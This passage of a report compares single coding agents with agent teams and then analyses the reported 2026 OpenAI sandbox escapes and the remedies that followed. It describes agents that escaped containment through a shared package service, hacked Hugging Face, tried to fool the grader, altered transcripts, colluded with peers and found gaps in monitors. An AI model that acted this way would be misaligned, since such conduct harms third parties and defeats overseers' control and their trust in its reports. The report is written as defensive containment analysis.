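Companies have shown that teams of agents can build very large programs. The demonstrations below don't show that teams do better than a single agent, because none includes a properly graded run by one agent. They also come from firms that sell the agents or the models.

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 agents wrote a C compiler. The work took nearly 2,000 Claude Code sessions and cost about $20,000. The compiler has 100,000 lines of code and can build version 6.9 of the Linux kernel for three kinds of processor.

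*Link* (2026), a blog post about the project, explains that the agents could work without active supervision largely because Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had designed the tests, the environment and the feedback that told them whether they were making progress. A compiler is unusually well suited to this approach because anyone can check it by compiling existing programs and running them. Carlini couldn't fix some of the compiler's limitations, such as a missing part for 16-bit code.

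Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler tools and the Swift language, reviewed the compiler's code. According to Willison's *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner was generally impressed and compared it to a competent textbook implementation that a strong undergraduate team might write. That is high praise for unattended agents, but it also places their compiler well below professional ones.

Cursor's experiments are more informative about coordination because the company had to change its scheme several times. Its goal was to build a web browser from scratch. The project began with one agent running Claude Opus 4.5, which lost track of the work and kept announcing success too early. Lin, in *Towards self-driving codebases*, describes the designs that followed:

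1. Agents with equal roles coordinated through a shared file with locks. Twenty agents achieved the throughput of one to three, and none took on the difficult tasks.
2. A planner wrote a plan, an executor assigned it to workers, and a judge decided whether to continue. The slowest worker held up everyone else.
3. The executor also took over the planning. With so many duties, it sometimes stopped starting workers, did their work itself or declared the job finished too early.
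4. Planners now divide the work and may start further planners for parts of it. Workers each do one task in their own copy of the repository, talk to nobody and send a report to the planner that requested the task.

In January 2026, Lin reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that hundreds of agents running at once under the fourth design wrote over a million lines of code in about a week. The following month, Cursor announced long-running agents for its higher-priced plans in *Expanding our long-running agents research preview* (2026).

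The browser agents were this fast partly because Cursor gave up some reliability. When it required every commit to be free of errors, one small mistake could stop the whole system, and many agents would try to fix it at the same time. So the company accepted a small, steady rate of errors and recommended a final repair pass before release. Nobody intervened during the run, but people had chosen the goal and, between runs, rewritten the instructions. The architecture of an early version couldn't be extended into a complete browser, which Lin attributes to the original instructions.

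Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes how Cursor tested an improved system in July 2026 on a task with a clearer measure of success. Agents had to rebuild the SQLite database in Rust from its 835-page manual, without internet access or the original code. Cursor graded the result on a large test suite that the agents didn't know about, and people reviewed the code for shortcuts. The old and new systems had the same models and time limit.

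After four hours, the new system passed between 73% and 85% of the tests, depending on the models, while the old one passed between 11% and 77%. With Grok 4.5, the old system produced more than 70,000 merge conflicts before Cursor paused it, while the new one produced fewer than a thousand. With Claude Fable 5 as planner, both versions eventually passed every test, but the old one used 64,305 lines of code for the database engine and the new one used 9,908. Because Cursor kept the models the same, this comparison is the clearest evidence in these demonstrations that the platform's design matters.

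Cursor's test still doesn't compare a team with one agent. Cursor also ran Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 "on their own", which could mean either a single agent or a team that used one model for every role. It graded those runs only informally and draws no conclusions about their quality.

Some of Cursor's lessons also changed within months. In January, Lin wrote that workers could handle conflicts themselves and that an agent for integrating their work only slowed things down. In July, he wrote that workers are bad at resolving conflicts, and the new system has a neutral agent resolve them. Newer models weren't always easier to coordinate, either. Cursor used GPT-5.5 because GPT-5.6 Sol went into runaway loops.

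The new system also combines several kinds of reviewer. Some get the worker's full transcript, others get only its output or the codebase, and some run on different models. This is meant to keep their errors independent. Lin suspects that combining reviewers this way contributed a lot to the quality of the results, but he didn't run the system without it.

All four model combinations in the new system eventually passed the full suite. Costs ranged from $1,339, with Opus 4.8 as the planner and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 as the worker, to $10,565, with GPT-5.5 in both roles. Workers used at least 69% of the tokens, so a company can save the most by choosing a cheaper worker model.

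### Cognition against teams, Anthropic for them

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, became the best-known opponent of agent teams in June 2025, when its co-founder published *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025). *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (jxnl.co, 2025), a report on a session with him, argues that splitting a task loses important context, as in a game of telephone. In the date-fix job, an implementer might learn from an old comment that some customers import dates from spreadsheets. If it doesn't pass this on, the tester won't know to test for it. A single agent that does both jobs still has the comment in its context, at least until the harness summarises that context and leaves the comment out.

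Anthropic, by contrast, reported that a team of agents outperformed a single agent on research tasks. According to figures quoted by a user on the forum of Arize, which makes monitoring tools, a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal evaluation. Anthropic also reported that agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and that multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many as a chat.

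A team seems to use nearly four times as many tokens as one agent (15 divided by four), roughly in line with the factor of three implied by Kim and colleagues' efficiency figures. The quoted comparison doesn't mention equal budgets, so some of the gain may have come from doing more work. It would be fair to compare a team with one agent that tries the job four times, using tests to select the best attempt. If each attempt succeeded half the time and the attempts were independent, at least one would succeed in 94% of jobs. But attempts by one model tend to share mistakes, and the tests have to be good enough to identify a correct attempt.

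The two companies were mostly discussing different kinds of work. Several agents can read different sources at once without interfering with one another, but agents writing to the same program have to make compatible decisions. Cognition later made almost the same distinction. Ten months after the first post, Yan described designs that had worked in *Multi-Agents*. According to the summary on gu-log, one agent does all the writing and the others contribute "intelligence, not actions".

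One of these designs is Devin Review, in which a reviewing agent starts with a clean context instead of the writer's history. The company reports that it finds an average of two bugs per pull request, about 58% of them severe, but the summary doesn't include the number of false alarms. The clean context fits the opening calculation, since a reviewer that hasn't read the writer's reasoning is less likely to repeat its mistakes.

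Cursor and Cognition both avoid the situation in CooperBench, where two agents with equal authority have to settle a shared design by chatting. Cursor doesn't follow Cognition's rule, since it lets hundreds of agents write code. But its planners don't write code, its workers don't negotiate with one another, and its July system requires planners to make sure that no question is decided in two parts of the project.

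### Which jobs suit a team

| Kind of job | Sensible choice | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Small repair that one agent usually gets right | One agent, plus automatic tests | A team has little to add |
| Two features that touch the same code | One agent for both | Design decisions have to fit together |
| Steps in a strict order | One agent | Each handoff can lose information |
| Searching a large codebase or many documents | One lead with several readers | The readers don't depend on one another |
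| Reviewing a risky change | One writer and a separate reviewer | A fresh context may catch what the writer missed |
| Large project with separable parts and a strong test suite | Planners and workers | The work is too large for one context, and the tests expose errors |

The date bug is a small repair whose steps must be done in order, so one agent would probably fix it about as reliably as the team, for perhaps a quarter of the $0.96. The company still has two reasons to keep some of the other roles. A reviewer that doesn't share the implementer's context can take a second look at the work. Using separate agents also lets the company prevent the one that reads strangers' comments from changing the code, which helps with containment rather than correctness.

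The implementer and the tester write in different directories, so the team already comes close to having a single writer. The company can make its reviewer more independent by running it on another vendor's model. It can also test whether the team is worth its cost by giving some jobs to a single agent with the same token budget, a comparison largely missing from the published evidence.

```yaml
agents:
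  # roles as before
  implementer: the only agent that edits the parser
  reviewer:    another vendor's model; sees the task and the changes, not the implementer's reasoning

comparison:
  sample:  one job in ten, chosen at random, goes to a single agent
  budget:  same total tokens as the team; spare tokens pay for further attempts
  measure: faults that people find in review or within 60 days of the merge
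```

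## What have the containment failures of 2026 shown?

In July 2026, limits much like the date-fix team's failed at OpenAI. During an internal test, agents reached the internet from sandboxes that should have had no access to it, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The case is unusually well documented because OpenAI published two accounts of it and outside investigators published a third.

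### The test environment

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent has to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve hidden text called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full ability, so it turned off the classifiers that normally block high-risk cyber activity.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes an environment that had several of the same protections as the date-fix team's. Each run had its own container, with a shell, Python and a tool for installing packages. Separate controls restricted each container's network access. The agents got packages from an internal service, so the containers didn't have to contact public registries.

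In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of these agents in early July. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They estimate that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public product.

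### From a request for help to an attack

On July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible used the package service to leave a request for help where other agents could find it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through the service, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

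The agents were trying to get good marks. Within hours they had worked out the flags without solving the tasks, but they believed the grader would also read their transcripts to check how they had done it. They spent days looking for ways to fool this check, and attacked Hugging Face partly to find clues about it. OpenAI's grader made no such check, so the agents could have scored full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

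They ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They also attacked OpenAI's own network and had administrator access to a research cluster there by July 19. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data or its products.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert about its own systems on July 19, eight days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's staff connected the alert to the break-in the next day, when they compared findings with Hugging Face.

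### A package service that every sandbox could write to

In OpenAI's design, a container counted as isolated if it had no direct internet access. But the containers could reach the package service, which could reach the internet to fetch packages. Agents in different containers could also use the service to leave things for one another.

Agents had discovered this before July, while doing tasks unrelated to hacking. On May 12, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It left a note in the package service asking whether anyone had the file, and other agents began finding such notes the next day. By May 26, agents had also used the service to reach the internet.

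A stronger sandbox wouldn't have closed this path, because the agents were using a connection that the platform allowed. On July 9, an agent that had already broken out of its sandbox tried to contact the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked that attempt, but the agent then got out through the shared package service.

### One credential for many workloads

OpenAI had given many workloads the same credential for the package service. The credential let agents write files, so they could build their first message board without exploiting any flaw. In late June, other agents started with the same credential and gained administrator rights over the service.

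OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on July 5 and 6, after the agents' heavy use had caused an outage. It also rebuilt the service, which erased the message board, but the agents had a new one two days later. Removing the credential was right, but the agents no longer needed it, because the rebuilt service still let one agent leave traces that another could read.

This matters for the date-fix team, whose package mirror lets agents download packages but not publish them. That rule blocks ordinary uploads, but the next agent may still be able to see how an earlier one used the mirror. Only a separate cache for each job would come close to preventing that.

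### Monitors that didn't cover the test

A chain-of-thought monitor is a model or program that reads an agent's written reasoning along with its actions and flags anything suspicious. Before the incident, OpenAI ran such monitors on many of its training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, but not on these evaluations.

There would have been plenty to flag, because many agents wrote openly that their actions were out of bounds. One wrote that attacking another company with a leaked token was "arguably unauthorized", then continued in order to get the solution.

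OpenAI claims in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitors would have caught the early activity and paged its security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, given how explicit the agents were. But OpenAI had used its investigation of the incident to make the monitors better at detecting the kinds of behaviour involved, so the claim is weaker evidence of how they would handle a new kind of incident. OpenAI also doesn't report how many false alarms the same monitors would have raised on the tens of thousands of other runs, and staff who get many false alarms may respond more slowly to a real one.

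### An alert that didn't stop the run

Even a timely alert helps only if someone acts on it. On June 27, two weeks before the attack, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual scanning inside its research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were also using the package service as a message board and a route through the network. The on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run, and it continued.

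The package service failed under the agents' traffic a week later. This time, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, fixed the flaws they had found and let the evaluations resume on July 7.

The leaders who handled the July outage didn't realise how significant the message board was, although another team had seen agents use one in late May. OpenAI had the main facts by the end of June, but they were spread among people who each saw part of the problem. It now says it should have responded sooner to some early signals. OpenAI lacked a rule for which signs require a pause and who can order one, and more logging wouldn't have helped much.

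### Why so many agents joined in

Most of the agents on the message board had been given a task that may have had no solution. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI also let some agents reason at far greater length than its products allow, and agents that worked longer were more likely to end up on the board.

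OpenAI traces part of this behaviour to training. Agents had sometimes earned rewards by getting round a broken task, which made them more likely to try again. The company also trains its models to cooperate through an official messaging tool, and believes some of them extended this cooperation to improvised channels.

Once the board existed, the agents influenced one another. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main period of the attack quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope but wanted to help their "peers". One agent paused because it doubted it was allowed to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation.

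Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Their refusals didn't prevent the attack, because the others could carry on without them. This supports the date-fix team's rule that no message counts as approval, but the harness has to enforce it, because an agent that decides for itself whether a colleague's "GO" is valid may get it wrong.

### A hundredfold reduction, with conditions

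After the incident, OpenAI also built a test to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI found that this tendency "can drop over 100x" when the model runs with the harness and system prompt of a finished product instead of the lighter prompt used for research models.

If that holds, it is strong evidence that the software around a model changes what the model does. But OpenAI's technical report calls the experiments preliminary, and neither account gives the underlying rates. The word "can" also leaves open how large the drop usually is. OpenAI credits ChatGPT's harness and system prompt in one place and Codex's in another, so it is unclear whether OpenAI tested both.

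The number of agents also matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of 20,000 agents, or 1,000, would attack infrastructure under the research prompt. If a system prompt reduced that number a hundredfold, ten would remain, and in July one request for help started a message board that drew in hundreds of agents. A system prompt can therefore reduce the number of attempts, but it can't replace an enforced limit.

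### What the outside investigation confirms

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, without payment, analyzing about 1,300 agent transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries. The counts of 1,200 agents, 70,000 messages and files, and 700 attackers come from their analysis.

Wijk and colleagues agree with OpenAI that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat, and that the agents did things together that they probably couldn't have done alone. The accounts differ somewhat on motive. OpenAI says the search for solutions online was a primary driver, though it also describes the agents' preoccupation with the grader. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, and cared less about finding answers.

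The accounts also differ on whether the records were altered. Some agents tried to alter their transcripts, but OpenAI says the logs its graders and monitors saw were unaffected. Wijk and colleagues found small altered entries in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed. These statements could both be true if the investigators' transcripts were separate from those logs. Either way, the finding supports the date-fix team's plan to compare its session log with the proxy's.

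The investigation's agreed scope left out OpenAI's safeguards and remedies, so the investigators didn't confirm the claims about monitors and system prompts. They also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They caught several of these agents' errors and expect that they missed others.

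### What OpenAI changed

The left column of this table is a reading of the old design, not OpenAI's own wording:

| Assumption that failed | Remedy |
|---|---|
| A container is a strong enough boundary | All workloads in this research environment have to run in microVMs |
| A container without direct internet access is offline | Outbound traffic blocked by default, then opened only to approved destinations; package service removed from the environment |
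| Workloads can share a credential | Shared credential removed from new workloads |
| Tests in a sandbox don't need reasoning monitors | Monitoring required for reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Staff will stop a run when an alert is serious enough | Staff have to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false |

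Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the expanded monitoring uses classifiers to inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators. The investigators examine the agent's tool calls, its available reasoning and the order of events. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the model calls it covers.

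OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern, and staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a real problem. Even if everyone meets these targets, a severe case could run for about an hour before anyone pauses it. That is much shorter than the two weeks between the June alert and the attack, but it is still a long time for agents that can post over a thousand messages in three hours. OpenAI says it eventually wants to fully automate shutdowns for severe problems.

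OpenAI is also changing how it trains its models. It wants to reward them for stopping safely or reporting that a task is broken, and to teach them to distrust instructions from agents without authority. In August, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it worked on security and monitoring.

### The September incident

These changes didn't prevent another escape. By September, OpenAI had moved the training of its most capable models into what it calls an offline world, a stored copy of parts of the web. On September 20, a model in training used a configuration error to get out and contacted an external chatbot. OpenAI paused this training again and resumed it on October 1.

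Monitoring, one of the remedies, does seem to have worked. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, OpenAI says its monitor detected the escape. In July, the company had to piece together what had happened from a security alert and a victim's disclosure. A single detection doesn't show how many incidents the monitors miss, but it suggests they can catch an agent after the sandbox has failed.

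During the pause, OpenAI set its own agent teams to attack the training environment, which still had a few outside connections for measurements, logging and logins. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found flaws in almost all of these services that gave them limited internet access. They also escaped from virtual machines and found ways to communicate between supposedly isolated tasks. So neither the microVMs that OpenAI introduced in July nor the date-fix team's should count as a final barrier.

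OpenAI said these tests revealed no path to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" without its monitors noticing, as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This doesn't rule out paths that take more effort to exploit, or easy ones that the monitors would notice. OpenAI says it has since repaired the flaws and made such tests a permanent part of its work.

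METR and Redwood Research had meanwhile found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring during a separate pilot review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified this. Agents may find gaps in a monitor, as they did in the package service.

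### A central stop

In November, OpenAI introduced a system called Control Room, which addresses the problem of the June alert more directly. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that every research job gets an identifier from a central service. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the program that runs the model checks with the service whether the job may continue. If a monitor or a person has stopped the job, the model stops producing output for it within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, all jobs lose access to the models.

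The stop cuts off an agent's model calls. The agent can't take its next step without one, so this stops it wherever it is running, even if it has taken over the sandbox or the job's own code. However, programs it has already started can keep running. The 35 seconds also begin only after someone or something decides to intervene, and on June 27 OpenAI's staff decided not to intervene.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI hasn't published independent test results for Control Room, or figures for how often it has stopped jobs and how many of those stops were false alarms. Outside evaluators may provide better evidence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has agreed to give four evaluators access to its internal systems, and that METR will assess OpenAI's monitoring.

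It is also hard to tell from incident counts whether containment is improving, because the counts partly reflect how hard people have looked. OpenAI has been searching its records since July, and by late October it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. In November, California sued the company, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

### Incidents at other companies

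OpenAI's rivals, including Anthropic, have also disclosed incidents in which their models attacked other organisations' websites and systems or took unsanctioned actions there, according to Business Standard. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* also mentions reports of misbehaviour by Google's AI. A company therefore shouldn't expect to avoid such incidents just by choosing another vendor's model. OpenAI's September escape began with a configuration error, so a company should also check before each job that the limits in its configuration file are in force.

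### How much of this applies to a coding team?

The date-fix team differs from OpenAI's agents in nearly every respect that made the July attack likely. Its task is to repair a parser rather than break into a program, and that task has a solution. The team has four members instead of tens of thousands, and it would use released models with their normal safeguards. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* makes a similar distinction and notes that models in development may not have finished their safety training. The share of agents that joined the attack is therefore not a valid estimate of how often coding agents misbehave.

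Despite this distinction, the incident is still relevant because GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack, and customers use that model for programming. The first notes in the package service came from agents that couldn't finish ordinary tasks because something was missing. This happens often in software work, for example when a test needs a service that is down. An agent in Anthropic's incident log faced the same kind of obstacle on a smaller scale when it got a login error and went looking for other access tokens.

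The design faults are more likely than the rates to apply to other deployments. Ordinary companies commonly have a package service that all sandboxes use, a credential that several jobs share, a monitor that covers only some of the work, and an alert that nobody has the authority to act on. None of these faults depends on a model trained for research or on a cyber test. An attacker who has injected text into a bug report could exploit them, whatever the agents are inclined to do.

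The date-fix team already avoids the first two within a single job, but a company that runs hundreds of such jobs would connect them all through one package mirror. The team also has no rule yet for alerts, and no way for an agent to say that its task can't be done. Its new entries fill those gaps:

```yaml
execution_environment:
  # the other entries stay as before
  network:
    packages:    internal mirror; download only, with a separate cache for each job
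  startup_check: try to reach a blocked host; start the agents only if this fails

agents:
  # roles as before
  impossible_task: any agent may stop and report this to a person

alerts:
  watch:       tool calls, refused requests and the proxy's log, for every job
  severe:      stop the job automatically; a person decides whether it may resume
  unclear:     stop the job after 30 minutes unless a person has ruled out a problem
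  stop_point:  a gateway for model calls, outside the harnesses and sandboxes
  if_it_fails: no model calls until the gateway works again
```
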